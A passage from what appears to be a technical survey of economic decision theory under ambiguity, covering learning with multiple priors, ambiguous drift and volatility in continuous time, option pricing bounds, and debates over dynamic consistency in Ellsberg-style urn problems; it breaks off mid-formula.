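More evidence can increase ambiguity for a time. With the changing urn and a cutoff of 0.1, the probability of a black coin ball can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 after three black balls in five draws. With a cutoff of 0.001, the range is wider after 20 draws than after five if the share of black balls stays the same, because a longer record can be interpreted in more ways.

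The main theorem shows that all surviving posteriors concentrate in the long run on a single value of the fixed features. It assumes that the observed frequencies converge, that this value alone fits them best, and that the priors do not give it arbitrarily small positive weight. But the set of likelihoods remains. If 60% of a very long series of draws are black, a person with the ambiguous urn is sure that it holds three black balls, and values a bet on black at 0.6. A person with the changing urn is sure that the coin ball is black, but the next urn may hold anywhere from two to four black balls. This person values a bet on black at 0.4 and a bet on white at 0.2.

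This result requires a cutoff above zero. With a cutoff of zero, the person would never rule out the possibility that the coin ball is white and past urns happened to hold as many black balls as possible.

Epstein and Schneider apply the model to an investor who estimates the average return on US shares. At the 5% significance level, the investor keeps every average within 1.96s/√T of the sample average after T years, where s is volatility. With a volatility of 19%, the half-width of this range is 7.4 percentage points after 25 years and 3.7 after 100. In units of θ, the half-width is 1.96/√T, or 0.39 and 0.20. In one version, a further 1.2 percentage points either way remains however long the sample.

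An ambiguity-averse investor with logarithmic utility who looks only one short period ahead, and who expects eventually to learn the average return exactly, holds 5.8% of wealth in shares in December 1976 and 59.3% in December 2004. Growing confidence causes part of this increase. A Bayesian with the same utility responds to the sample average but not to its precision, at least in the standard case with a diffuse prior. To match both holdings, a Bayesian would have to have been almost certain in 1926 that shares would do worse than the safe asset. That Bayesian would have sold shares short in every year before 1963, whereas the ambiguity-averse investor holds more than 20% of wealth in shares in the early 1960s.

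The model answers the complaint that there is no rule for learning, but it still leaves much to the modeller. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they have no axioms for the rule. The modeller also chooses which features the person tries to learn, how wide the set of likelihoods is and how strict the plausibility test is. It is also not settled that ambiguity disappears, even with a single urn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* proposes a different test, under which ambiguity can persist, to accommodate experiments in which people kept violating Savage's axioms.

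### Learning about drift in continuous time

Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2022, put learning into the Chen–Epstein model itself. A person observes a signal Z with constant drift m and known volatility s. The drift takes one of two values, and a set of priors gives a range for the probability of the higher one. The person updates each prior by Bayes' rule and calculates the expected drift m̂ under each. Taking W = Z/s as the driving process, Epstein and Ji set

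Θ_t = { −m̂/s : one value for each prior in the original set }.

Suppose that s = 1, the drift is either 0.2 or −0.2, and the probability of 0.2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected drift then ranges from −0.08 to 0.08. If the signal has risen by 5 after 25 years, the odds on the higher drift are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. The probability now lies between 0.76 and 0.95, and the expected drift between about 0.10 and 0.18. If the signal is instead back at zero, the range is the same as at the start, because that outcome is equally likely under either drift.

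Applying the maxmin rule directly to the original priors about m would make choices inconsistent over time, as in the example of two coin flips with the same chance of heads. Epstein and Ji therefore use the updated priors only to determine Θ_t, and then allow every process θ that stays within it.

They use the model to ask how long a person should gather evidence before acting. In their main example, the person can bet on an urn that is half red or on either colour from an ambiguous urn. The ambiguous urn's share of red is either 3/8 or 5/8, and the probability that it is 5/8 lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. Before betting, the person can watch a signal with volatility 1 and drift equal to the ambiguous urn's share of red minus one half. Watching costs 0.01 per unit of time, and a winning bet pays 1.

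At ε = 0.04 the person watches until the signal has moved about 0.78 from zero, which takes about 0.6 units of time on average, and then bets on the ambiguous urn. The average time is almost the same without ambiguity. But once ε reaches 0.0488, the person bets on the known urn without watching the signal. At ε = 0.05 the probability of 5/8 lies between 0.475 and 0.525, and a Bayesian with any single prior in this range would watch the signal.

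The person declines because the signal is less informative in the worst case. Watching is useful if the signal moves far from zero in either direction, so the worst drift is the lowest available when the signal is positive and the highest when it is negative. The drift switched in the same way for the payoff |W(1)|. This switching drift combines updated beliefs from different original priors, and no Bayesian who starts from one of those priors expects it.

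The same happens when a statistician must decide between two hypotheses about the drift. If every Bayesian in the set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the statistician should too, but stopping may also be better when all of them would keep collecting data. Epstein and Ji suggest that the model can explain experiments in which some subjects passed up free chances to learn about an ambiguous urn, although this explanation requires a cost of watching, which may be mental effort.

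Ambiguity may persist because the environment keeps changing or because the decision maker chooses not to investigate, but neither explanation determines how large the ambiguity should be.

### How hard is a drift to detect?

One can limit κ by asking whether an investor could distinguish the priors using data. It seems unreasonable to fear a drift that the investor would almost certainly have detected in a century of returns. The detection-error probability is the probability of choosing the wrong model after seeing the data.

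Suppose that a statistician has watched W for T years and must say whether its drift is 0 or κ. If both were equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to choose the drift that makes the observed path more probable. For a constant drift this depends only on W_T, and the statistician chooses κ when W_T is above κT/2. If the drift is really 0, W_T has mean zero and standard deviation √T, so the statistician is wrong with probability

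Φ(−κ√T/2).

By symmetry, the other mistake has the same probability.

| κ | 1 year | 25 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.6% | practically nil |
| 3 | 7% | practically nil | practically nil |

A κ of 0.2 is hard to dismiss even with a century of data, but a κ of 3 is not credible as a lasting feature of any market with a few years of records. Jeong, Kim and Park estimated κ at 0.36 in their early draft, using 47 years of share returns. Over that period, the error probability for a κ of 0.36 is about 11%, compared with 50% for a guess. It is 37% for a κ of 0.1 and 2% for a κ of 0.6, the ends of the plausible range for their estimate.

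Hansen and Sargent have used this kind of calculation to decide how much doubt to attribute to a decision maker, and *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) applies it to doubts about both the dynamics and hidden states. They usually find the worst case for one decision problem first, then check how hard that worst case is to detect. For a Chen–Epstein set, one would like a single limit that holds for every decision problem.

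### Does the test discipline a rectangular set?

The calculation compares two constant drifts, whereas a rectangular set also contains drifts that change at every moment. Balter and Pelsser (2015) prove in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* that, among all priors with |θ| at most k, a constant drift of size k is the easiest to tell from the reference measure.

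Their proof uses the density process z, which is also the likelihood ratio that the best test uses. Balter and Pelsser fix the chance of a false alarm and rewrite the test's power, its probability of detecting a true alternative, as the expected value of a convex function of z_T. Because z is a martingale, its mean is always 1, so only a wider spread can raise this expected value. The volatility of z is proportional to |θ|, so the power is highest when |θ| equals k at every moment.

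The sign of θ does not affect how hard a prior is to detect. If |θ| always equals k, the logarithm of z_T has the same normal distribution whether the drift is constant or reverses each time W crosses zero. The prior that was worst for |W(1)| is therefore exactly as hard to detect as a constant drift of κ, even for a statistician who knows the rule that sets its drift.

With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a power of 80%, Balter and Pelsser's limit is

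k = 2.48/√T.

This is about 0.25 for T = 100 and 0.50 for T = 25. With several components of W, the limit applies to the length of the vector θ, so the set is a disc or a ball. A box is less suitable because θ is longer at its corners. With two components and κ = 0.2 for each, θ has length 0.28 at the corners, and the error probability over a century is 8% there, compared with 16% for a θ of length 0.2.

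Choosing κ so that the priors are hard to distinguish from P has other shortcomings. The rectangular set leaves out many priors that are just as hard to detect, such as one with a drift of 2.48 in a single year of the century and zero in the rest. The set of all hard-to-detect priors is not rectangular, because it limits the total departure from P over the century, so the drift allowed in one year depends on the drift in the others. The criterion also compares each prior only with P, so two priors in the set can be easy to tell apart. With κ = 0.2 and a century of data, a statistician choosing between drifts of −0.2 and 0.2 is wrong only about 2% of the time.

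Past data also cannot limit future drifts without a further assumption. A prior under which the drift of W has been zero until today and will be 3 from tomorrow fits the past data exactly as well as P does. An investor who takes the sequence of different urns seriously has no statistical reason to exclude this prior, so the argument that ambiguity survives learning also weakens the case for using past data to measure ambiguity. To exclude the prior, the investor must believe that the range of possible drifts is stable even though the drifts themselves are not.

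Balter and Pelsser imagine a test at a future date instead of relying on the record. Their T is the period over which the investor expects no structural break, and the investor chooses the test's error rates. These quantities are easier to interpret than κ, but the resulting κ depends heavily on T. A κ of 0.2 corresponds to about 154 years without a break, 0.5 to about 25 years, and 3 to about eight months. An investor who expects only 25 years without a break would have a κ of 0.5, and would hold no shares in the earlier portfolio example, where the market price of risk is 0.4.

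## What if volatility is ambiguous too?

Chen and Epstein's decision maker can doubt the drift of W at every moment but is certain of its volatility. Epstein and Ji dropped this certainty in their 2013 article on ambiguous volatility. Studies of asset markets find that volatility changes in complicated ways, and economists usually respond with equally complicated models. Suppose that two econometricians recommend different models and both fit the data. An investor may doubt that either model is right. Instead of giving each a probability of one half, Epstein and Ji's investor allows for every volatility process that stays between the two models' values at each date and in each history.

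### Why no density links two volatilities

Girsanov's theorem can't produce such a set of priors. Take a share that now costs $100, with a price X that follows

dX = s dW,

where s is either 10 or 20 dollars, or 10% or 20% of the starting price. As with the earlier volatilities of 16% and 20%, the sum of squared price changes differs between the two priors, even over a single minute. The priors are therefore mutually singular: each rules out the paths on which the other puts all its probability, so no density links them.

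With just these two priors, their average could serve as the reference measure, because it gives positive probability to both groups of paths. A weighted average would also work for any countable set of priors. But an interval of volatilities is uncountable, and each constant s between 10 and 20 has its own group of paths, with no overlap between groups. Under any probability measure, fewer than n of these groups can have probability above 1/n, for each n, so at most countably many have positive probability. Therefore, no single measure can determine which events are impossible.

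Some pairs of priors are singular on only some paths. Suppose one prior keeps s at 10 for a year, while another keeps it at 10 for six months and then raises it to 20 only if the price has fallen. The two priors agree on paths where the price is up after six months and are singular on the rest.

### Building priors from paths

Epstein and Ji introduce their set with a sequence of urns. Each urn holds 100 balls, with equal numbers of red and green and at most 20 yellow. A red ball moves the process up by √Δ, a green ball moves it down by √Δ, and a yellow ball leaves it where it is. The average change is zero for any permitted urn, but the variance of a step may be anywhere from 0.8Δ to Δ. In the earlier random walk, the range of variances per unit of time vanished as the steps became shorter, but here it remains because the possible share of yellow balls does not depend on Δ.

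For continuous time, Epstein and Ji (2011), in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time*, give the full construction. Θ_t now contains pairs (μ, s) of a drift and a volatility. The modeller picks a permitted pair for every date and history and solves

dX = μ dt + s dW,

where W is a Brownian motion under P. The distribution of the path of X is then one prior, and varying the choice of pairs gives the whole set. Girsanov's theorem keeps the paths and changes their probabilities, whereas this method keeps the probabilities and changes the paths. If Θ_t allows only one volatility, the ambiguity concerns drift alone, as in the Chen–Epstein model. Θ_t can also tie the two together, so that a high drift always comes with a high volatility.

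As in the Chen–Epstein model, Θ_t must be bounded, compact, convex and measurable. Epstein and Ji also require volatility to stay above some positive level and Θ_t to vary continuously with the path.

The rectangular idea carries over to ambiguous volatility, because the choice of drift and volatility after one history does not limit the choice after another. Nutz and van Handel (2012) show in *Constructing Sublinear Expectations on Path Space* that stability under pasting, with some technical conditions, still gives the law of iterated expectations when the priors have no common reference measure. Their result holds at stopping times as well as at fixed dates.

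### What "almost surely" has to mean

In the Chen–Epstein model, an event that is certain under one prior is certain under all of them, but this need not hold when volatility is ambiguous. For example, "Volatility over the first year was 20" is certain under one prior and impossible under another. Epstein and Ji therefore use a stricter notion of certainty from Laurent Denis and Claude Martini, under which a statement holds quasi-surely if it has probability one under every prior in the set. "Volatility over the first year was between 10 and 20" holds quasi-surely. Two consumption plans count as the same only if they are equal quasi-surely.

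Updating also has to be defined differently, because Bayes' rule doesn't apply after an event of probability zero. Suppose the price has moved for a year with a volatility of 10. This has probability zero under the prior with a constant volatility of 20, so that prior's conditional probabilities are undefined. But such a year is possible under other priors, so the decision maker needs a plan for it.

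Epstein and Ji solve this by having every hypothesis specify a drift and a volatility after every history, even those it rules out. To update, one takes the path observed so far and continues the equation for X from there. The hypothesis that volatility is always 20 then implies a volatility of 20 from now on, even though volatility was not always 20 over the past year. This defines conditional beliefs path by path, much as a modeller working on a tree starts from beliefs about the next step at each node.

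With these conditional beliefs, utility satisfies the same recursion as in the Chen–Epstein model, and Epstein and Ji prove that exactly one utility process solves it if f is Lipschitz in v. If two plans agree until a later date τ and one is quasi-surely at least as good at τ, that plan is also at least as good at the start.

However, the strict half of dynamic consistency fails. Suppose that the worst prior for a person's consumption plan has a constant volatility of 20. Someone offers to add a free bonus at the end of a year, paid in full if volatility over the year was 10 and shrinking to nothing at about 16. The bonus never pays under the worst prior, so at the start the person is indifferent to the offer. After a year with a volatility of 10, the person strictly prefers the plan with the bonus. This can't happen in the Chen–Epstein model, because an event that is possible under one prior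 is also possible under the worst one. Epstein and Ji respond by requiring a chosen plan to remain optimal quasi-surely at later dates, which here selects the plan with the bonus.

### Curvature decides the worst case

Let v(t, x) be the lowest expected value of a payoff when the price is x at date t. The price has no drift, and its volatility may be anywhere between 10 and 20. Over a short time Δ, the spread of possible prices changes the average of v by about ½s²v_xxΔ, where v_xx is the second derivative of v with respect to the price. The worst case makes this as low as possible, so

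v_t + min over s of ½s²v_xx = 0.

The minimum is at s = 20 where v is concave and at s = 10 where v is convex. Under κ-ignorance, with a known volatility of 1, the equation would be

v_t + ½v_xx − κ|v_x| = 0.

Doubt about drift therefore acts on the slope of the value function, and doubt about volatility acts on its curvature.

Epstein and Ji illustrate this with a straddle, a pair of options that together pay the distance between the share price at expiry and a fixed price. With a fixed price of 100 and one year to expiry, the expected payoff under a constant volatility s is 0.798s. The owner's payoff is convex, so the worst case is the lowest volatility, which values the straddle at $7.98. The seller's payoff is concave, so the worst case is the highest volatility, which values the obligation at −$15.96. A risk-neutral person with these priors would therefore buy the straddle only below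 $7.98 and sell it only above $15.96.

The value of a bet that pays 1 if the price ends above 100 is convex in the price below 100 and concave above, so the worst volatility is 10 below 100 and 20 above. If the price starts at 100, it then ends on average twice as far from 100 when it ends above as when it ends below. Since the average change is zero, the price must be half as likely to end above 100 as below. The bet is therefore worth 1/3, although every constant volatility would make it worth 1/2. By symmetry, a bet that the price ends below 100 is also worth 1/3. The two bets on Ellsberg's ambiguous urn have the same values when the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

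Peng (2006), in *G-Expectation, G-Brownian Motion and Related Stochastic Calculus of Itô Type*, had already studied this equation with a maximum in place of the minimum, which gives the highest expected value. He used it to define G-Brownian motion, the counterpart of Brownian motion when volatility is known only to lie between two fixed bounds. Peng (2007), in *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty*, proved a central limit theorem for this theory, in which suitably scaled sums of independent shocks with zero mean and ambiguous variance approach a "G-normal" distribution instead of a normal one. A later shock can be independent of an earlier one without the earlier one being independent of it, so the order of events matters, as it does for rectangularity.

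### Portfolios

A risk-averse investor's value function is normally concave in wealth, so the investor fears high volatility whether they buy the risky asset or sell it short. Lin and Riedel (2014), in *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity*, show that if the lowest possible average return is above the safe rate r, the share of wealth in the asset is

x = (lowest average return − r) / (a × highest volatility²),

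where a is relative risk aversion, calculated from the investor's value function. Let a be 2, and let volatility be between 10% and 20%. If the average return is known to be four percentage points above the safe rate, the investor holds 50% of wealth in the asset. An investor who was sure that volatility was 10% would hold 200%.

Unlike doubt about drift, doubt about volatility alone never keeps the investor out of the market. The deduction for volatility is proportional to x², so the extra return outweighs it when the holding is small enough. If the average return is also ambiguous and could be above or below the safe rate, the investor holds nothing, as under κ-ignorance. Lin and Riedel prove that in each case the investor chooses the same policy as someone who maximises expected utility under the worst prior.

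Recent work extends these methods to other settings. *Pareto frontier of portfolio investment under volatility uncertainty and short-sale constraints market* (2026) adds volatility bounds to the one-period trade-off between average return and variance. *2BSDE with uncertain horizon and application to stochastic control in erratic environments* (2025) studies problems whose end date is also uncertain, and treats the worst volatility as the choice of an opponent called Nature.

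### Option prices become intervals

The Black–Scholes formula gives an option's price as the cost of a trading strategy that reproduces its payoff. The share's drift does not appear in the formula, so Epstein and Ji conclude that ambiguity about drift leaves the prices of standard options unchanged. Volatility does appear, and when it is ambiguous, generally no strategy reproduces the payoff exactly.

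Suppose a one-year option gives the right to buy a share for $100, its current price, and the interest rate is zero. The Black–Scholes price is $3.99 if volatility is 10% and $7.97 if it is 20%. A seller who receives $7.97 and trades as though volatility were 20% can always meet the obligation. Because the option's value is convex in the share price, the seller makes a profit whenever actual volatility is lower. A buyer who pays $3.99 or less and trades as though volatility were 10% can't lose. Hedging does not determine which price between these two is right. Terry Lyons, and separately Marco Avellaneda and colleagues, studied such bounds in the 1990s, and Epstein and Ji later showed how to express them through state prices.

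Epstein and Ji add a representative investor to obtain a single price. In their example, this investor has relative risk aversion above 1 and fears high volatility of total consumption. Every option on a claim to that consumption then has its Black–Scholes price at the highest volatility, whatever its payoff. The volatility inferred from option prices is therefore at least as high as any that can occur, which fits the finding that it tends to exceed the volatility that follows. The investor also demands higher excess returns. If the highest volatility is twice the usual estimate, the premium for a given asset is four times as large.

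For a relative risk aversion below 1, the example gives the opposite result, and options are priced at the lowest volatility. This happens because Epstein and Ji fix the average growth of the logarithm of consumption, so raising volatility from 10% to 20% also raises average consumption growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. If average consumption growth were fixed instead, the highest volatility would be the worst case for every risk-averse investor with this utility function.

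### Can't the investor just measure volatility?

If volatility is constant, an investor can estimate it from daily returns far sooner than they can estimate the average return. A critic can therefore object that a sophisticated investor has no reason to be unsure about volatility.

Epstein and Ji reply that an investor can measure past volatility, but decisions depend on future volatility. If volatility could only be a constant 10% or a constant 20%, briefly observing the market would show which it was. But their investor suspects that poorly understood factors may change volatility at any time, so ruling out a hypothesis about past volatility does not narrow the range of values it could take next.

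This answers the claim that ambiguity about volatility is impossible, but it does not justify a fixed range. With fixed bounds of 10% and 20%, the model still allows for 20% volatility tomorrow after ten years at 10%. If calm periods tend to last, the range should follow recent volatility. The general model lets Θ_t depend on history, but it also requires Θ_t to vary continuously with the path, which makes this harder. Nutz and van Handel point out that a similar condition in *Random G-expectations* (2010) did not allow bounds based directly on observed past volatility. Their construction, which covers ambiguity about volatility but not about drift, does not need the condition.

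There is also a way to make future volatility ambiguous without giving up equivalent priors. Let volatility itself follow

ds = m dt + b dW,

where b is known and the drift m is ambiguous. The investor then knows today's volatility but not next year's, and Chen and Epstein's methods apply. Epstein and Ji accept this in a limited sense, but object that it only moves the certainty from volatility to b, the volatility of volatility. They suspect that investors often know no more about b, and that their decisions are often no less sensitive to it, but they offer no estimates. Whether one needs mutually singular priors therefore depends on how abruptly volatility can change and how much a mistake about b would cost. Epstein and Ji themselves left open whether ambiguity about volatility matters empirically.

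## What does dynamic consistency rule out?

Sometimes a person's evidence implies that the ambiguity in two chances cancels out, so that a bet on both together has known odds. A rectangular set cannot represent this when news will arrive that separates the two chances. Dynamic consistency therefore rules out some choices that seem sensible, and theorists disagree about whether to give up those choices or dynamic consistency.

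### An urn with staged news

Epstein and Schneider use Ellsberg's three-colour urn to describe the conflict. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The decision maker believes that the probability p of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2, meaning that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue. The experimenter draws one ball, and each winning bet pays 1 unit of utility.

A bet on red or green wins with probability 1 − p, so it is worth 1/2. A bet on blue or green wins with probability 2/3 under every prior, so it is worth 2/3 and the decision maker prefers it. A bet on red alone, however, is worth 1/3 and a bet on blue alone is worth 1/6, so the decision maker prefers red to blue when green pays nothing. These preferences are the usual pattern in Ellsberg's experiment, and they violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that the ranking of two bets not depend on a payoff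 they share, here the payoff on green.

Now suppose that the decision maker learns midway whether the ball is green. If it is, both two-colour bets pay 1. If it is not, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of

(1/3) / (1/3 + p),

which lies between 2/5 and 2/3. The bet on red or green is then worth 0.4 and the bet on blue or green only 1/3. The decision maker started out preferring blue or green, but the other bet turns out to be better after one announcement and equally good after the other.

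The reversal occurs because a shortage of blue balls always means a surplus of green ones. The two offset each other in the bet on blue or green, so its odds are known at the start. Once the bettor learns that the ball is not green, the surplus can no longer make up for the shortage.

The rectangular hull of these priors lets the probability of green, g, range from 1/6 to 1/2 and the probability of red after "not green", q, range separately from 2/5 to 2/3. The bet on red or green wins with probability g + (1 − g)q, whose lowest value, at g = 1/6 and q = 2/5, is still 1/2. The bet on blue or green wins with probability g + (1 − g)(1 − q), whose lowest value, at g = 1/6 and q = 2/3, is 4/9. The decision maker now prefers red or green from the start and never changes their mind, but no longer makes the typical Ellsberg choice.

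Epstein and Schneider conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings, but only where a person has an intuitive preference that beliefs about the next step can't express. The urn is such a case because the two bets differ only in whether red or blue wins, and the next announcement doesn't reveal whether the ball is red or blue. Epstein and Schneider see no such problem in the usual models of macroeconomics and finance.

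Whether the Chen–Epstein model avoids the problem depends on the investor's beliefs about drift. An investor who considers each moment separately has no use for hedges between moments, but one who is sure that the drift is constant can use them. The earlier two-year contract is such a hedge, and a rectangular set undervalues it.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, use the same urn and accept the loss of the Ellsberg choice. They treat each prior as an expert's opinion, and the decision maker follows the most pessimistic expert. To restore consistency, they add experts until the group's opinions form the rectangular hull. They consider dynamic consistency fundamental to rationality, so they regard the group's first choice as a mistake. But one of the added experts believes the urn holds 50 red balls, even though everyone knows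 it holds 30.

### One order of news at a time

The Ellsberg choice creates no dynamic inconsistency if the announcement concerns red instead of green. Red has a known probability of 1/3, and after "not red" the probability of blue lies between 1/4 and 3/4. As Epstein and Schneider point out, the original set is rectangular for this announcement, so the decision maker can prefer the bet on "blue or green" at the start and remain consistent.

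But the hull built for news about green fails when the news is about red, just as the set for two coin flips failed when the results came in reverse order.

If every prior gives each colour a positive probability, no set with more than one prior is rectangular for both announcements. Rectangularity for news about green requires separate limits on the probability of green and on the ratio of red's probability to blue's. For news about red, the limits must instead be on the probability of red and on the ratio of blue's probability to green's. Both pairs of limits can describe the same set only if it contains a single prior.

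Consequentialism is the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) point out in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that any preferences satisfying both consequentialism and dynamic consistency for every possible announcement would also satisfy the sure-thing principle, which rules out Ellsberg's choices.

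In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009, quoted in Ceron and Vergopoulos) object to restricting a theory of updating to the cases where it works. They think a sensible theory should also cover what happens after a small change in the order in which information arrives.

Such a change also matters in continuous time. With κ = 0.5, a bet that W rises over the first year is worth 0.309, its probability when the drift is −0.5 throughout. Suppose the investor learns in advance that W will rise by 1 over the second year. The set contains a prior whose drift is −0.5 in the first year, then 0.5 in the second year if W has fallen and −0.5 if it has risen. Under this prior, the news makes a fall in the first year more likely, so the bet is now worth at most about 0.14. The Chen–Epstein model avoids such reversals by assuming that the investor learns about W only as it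 moves.

This assumption is not very restrictive for many questions in finance, because investors see prices as they occur. It is more restrictive for the question of what information an investor should acquire, because that decision determines the filtration.

### The value of information

If preferences are dynamically consistent, free information can't hurt. Suppose a person can choose an action a now or wait for news. Let V₁(a) be the action's value after the news, and V₀(a) its value now. With a rectangular set,

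min over m of E_m[ max over a of V₁(a) ] ≥ max over a of min over m of E_m[ V₁(a) ] = max over a of V₀(a),

where m is a probability measure for the news. The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of acting now. The inequality holds because choosing after the news is at least as good as any fixed choice, whatever the news is. The last equality requires rectangularity.

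With the original set for the three-colour urn, the equality fails. A person who waits for the news about green will choose red if the ball is not green. Before the news, this plan amounts to a bet on red or green, worth 1/2, whereas an immediate bet on blue or green is worth 2/3. The person would give up to 1/6 of the prize to bet without hearing the news. Savochkin and colleagues state that violations of dynamic consistency in general imply a negative value of information.

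They also note that such violations usually expose a person to a Dutch book, a series of trades that the person accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the prize is $100 and the person is risk neutral. Someone who holds the bet on red or green will pay $10 to exchange it for the bet on blue or green, and after learning that the ball is not green will pay $5 to change back. If the ball is green, both bets pay the same prize, so the person has lost $10 by exchanging them. If it is not green, the person ends up with the original bet and has lost $15.

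Rectangularity removes these problems only if the person uses the same set whether or not the news will arrive. Someone who applies maxmin to the set given by the evidence, and enlarges that set only as far as the expected news requires, does not do this. Without an announcement, they use the original set, and the best bet is worth 2/3. With an announcement about green, they use the hull, and the best bet is worth 1/2, so the announcement again appears to reduce the value by 1/6. To avoid this, they would have to use the hull even without an announcement, and so give up the Ellsberg choice in a one-stage problem.

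### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg's choices are not rational responses to ambiguity. If we accept them as rational, they argue, we must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They also argue that without a useful updating rule, a set of priors has little in common with what economists usually mean by a belief. In their view, people make Ellsberg's choices because they have learned to be careful when someone else can manipulate the odds, and they misapply this habit in experiments.

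The title of Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique, refers to three things a theorist might want but cannot fully combine: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider keep consequentialism and restrict the other two. They require dynamic consistency only for a given order of information, and they limit the attitudes to ambiguity that a person may have. Other theories give up different things, and Siniscalchi thinks the behaviour Al-Najjar and Weinstein find absurd is reasonable within the theory that produces it.

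Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that a person should be able to reflect on their choices without embarrassment. For Siniscalchi, theorists should therefore study only the preferences people keep after reflection, and if those are still inconsistent over time, theorists have to accept that as a fact about the person. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already argued that the person could change. A smoker may sensibly throw away their cigarettes because the craving has a physical cause, but a decision model is a mental construct that its user can revise. Siniscalchi answers that anyone who dislikes a model's recommendations can drop the model, so those who stand by the recommendations have the preferences it describes.

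This answer shows that people with inconsistent preferences need not be confused, but not that many would keep those preferences after seeing their consequences, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt. Savage and others stood by their Ellsberg choices after reflection, but those choices had no second stage. Siniscalchi doesn't believe that misapplied habits explain the results of the large body of experiments, some of which tried to control for such habits. He agrees, though, that abstract argument is unlikely to settle how people should choose over time, and calls for more evidence on how they actually choose.

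Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that existing theories of ambiguity aversion fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational. But he argues that a rational person aims for robust decisions and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions, and that what counts as robust depends on the context.

### Foreseeing one's own choices

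Consistent planning gives up dynamic consistency and keeps consequentialism. The idea goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people whose tastes change over time. A person first works out what they will choose at the last decision, given their preferences at that point. They treat this as a constraint on the decision before it, and so on back to the start. They thus choose the best plan among those they will carry out.

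Someone who can bet on the urn either before or after the news about green therefore bets before, knowing that after "not green" they would choose red even though they now want to choose blue. They also refuse the first trade in the Dutch book if they foresee the second. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that a person who fails to look ahead, and so can end up with a plainly worse result, is not rational.

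Siniscalchi denies that betting early reveals a dislike of information, because the person may bet early only to commit to blue. We can separate the two motives by letting the person commit to any plan in advance. The plan "bet on blue or green" is then worth 2/3 with or without the news, so the person is indifferent to hearing it. In general, information cannot hurt a person who can commit, because they can commit to ignoring it.

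In a variation of the example, a person who bets early must choose between a bet on "red or green" and a bet on blue alone, while a person who waits can choose a color after hearing whether the ball is green. The early bettor can get at most 1/2. Someone who waits and can commit to a plan gets 2/3, by choosing green if the ball is green and blue if it is not. Without commitment, they will choose red after "not green", which reduces the plan's worth to 1/2 and cancels the value of the information. Siniscalchi mentions another example, with four states, where information keeps part of its value.

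Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, shows that consistent planning can be derived from one person's preferences over whole decision trees, rather than from a game between several selves. The person can prefer a tree with fewer options because it removes a choice they would later make but now want to avoid. The approach works with any model of ambiguity and any updating rule, so it doesn't require a rectangular set. But the person still pays to avoid the news about green, and the approach explains that payment without reducing it.

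### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. After each event, the person applies Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, and which ones depends on the event and the options available at the start. Under these rules, a person can make typical Ellsberg choices and still be willing to follow the original plan. Robust control also requires a weaker form of consistency that preserves the chosen plan.

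In the three-colour urn, the person plans to bet on blue or green. After learning that the ball is not green, they can discard the priors with fewer than 20 blue balls. The lowest probability of blue is then 20/50, or 0.4. This equals the lowest probability of red, so the person is willing to follow the plan. If green had paid nothing, the person would have planned to bet on red and could have kept all the priors. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for such updates.

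Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that these updates distort beliefs and make sunk costs matter. In their example, the urn may hold any number of blue balls from 0 to 60, and a winning bet pays 10. The person can pay a fee at the start to make green a winning colour too. If the fee is 3, the best plan is to pay and bet on blue, which is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, compared with 3.33 for betting on red without paying. After the person learns that the ball is not green, one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules discards the priors with fewer than 15 blue balls, and the person bets on blue as planned. If the fee is 4, the person doesn't pay, keeps all the priors and bets on red.

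In both cases, the person who hears "not green" faces the same choice between red and blue, apart from a fee they cannot recover. Siniscalchi points out that the fee affects this choice only by determining which plan was best at the start. For Siniscalchi, the whole purpose of the theory is to let that plan affect later choices, so he disagrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that this is a defect.

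Siniscalchi nevertheless objects that, under this rule, whether a person perceives ambiguity can depend on what a bet pays. Suppose that the urn holds at most 30 blue balls, and that green pays 1. Betting on blue after "not green" is then part of a best plan. To protect this plan, the rule discards every prior except the one that gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so the person no longer perceives any ambiguity. If green pays nothing, the plan is to bet on red, and the rule keeps all the priors. The person has learned the same thing about the urn in both cases, so the difference fits poorly with Ellsberg's view that ambiguity depends on a person's information. The objection is stronger if we read the updated set as a belief about the urn than if the set only describes how the person will choose. But the second reading makes it harder to answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint that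 these sets are not beliefs.

### When wealth cannot change ambiguity aversion

Theorists who want more freedom than the maxmin rule allows can also look for a different recursive model. Marinacci and colleagues show that this freedom is limited. They study recursive preferences over an infinite horizon, with the same ambiguity about the shock in every period. Utility is

V = u(c₀) + β I(V₁),

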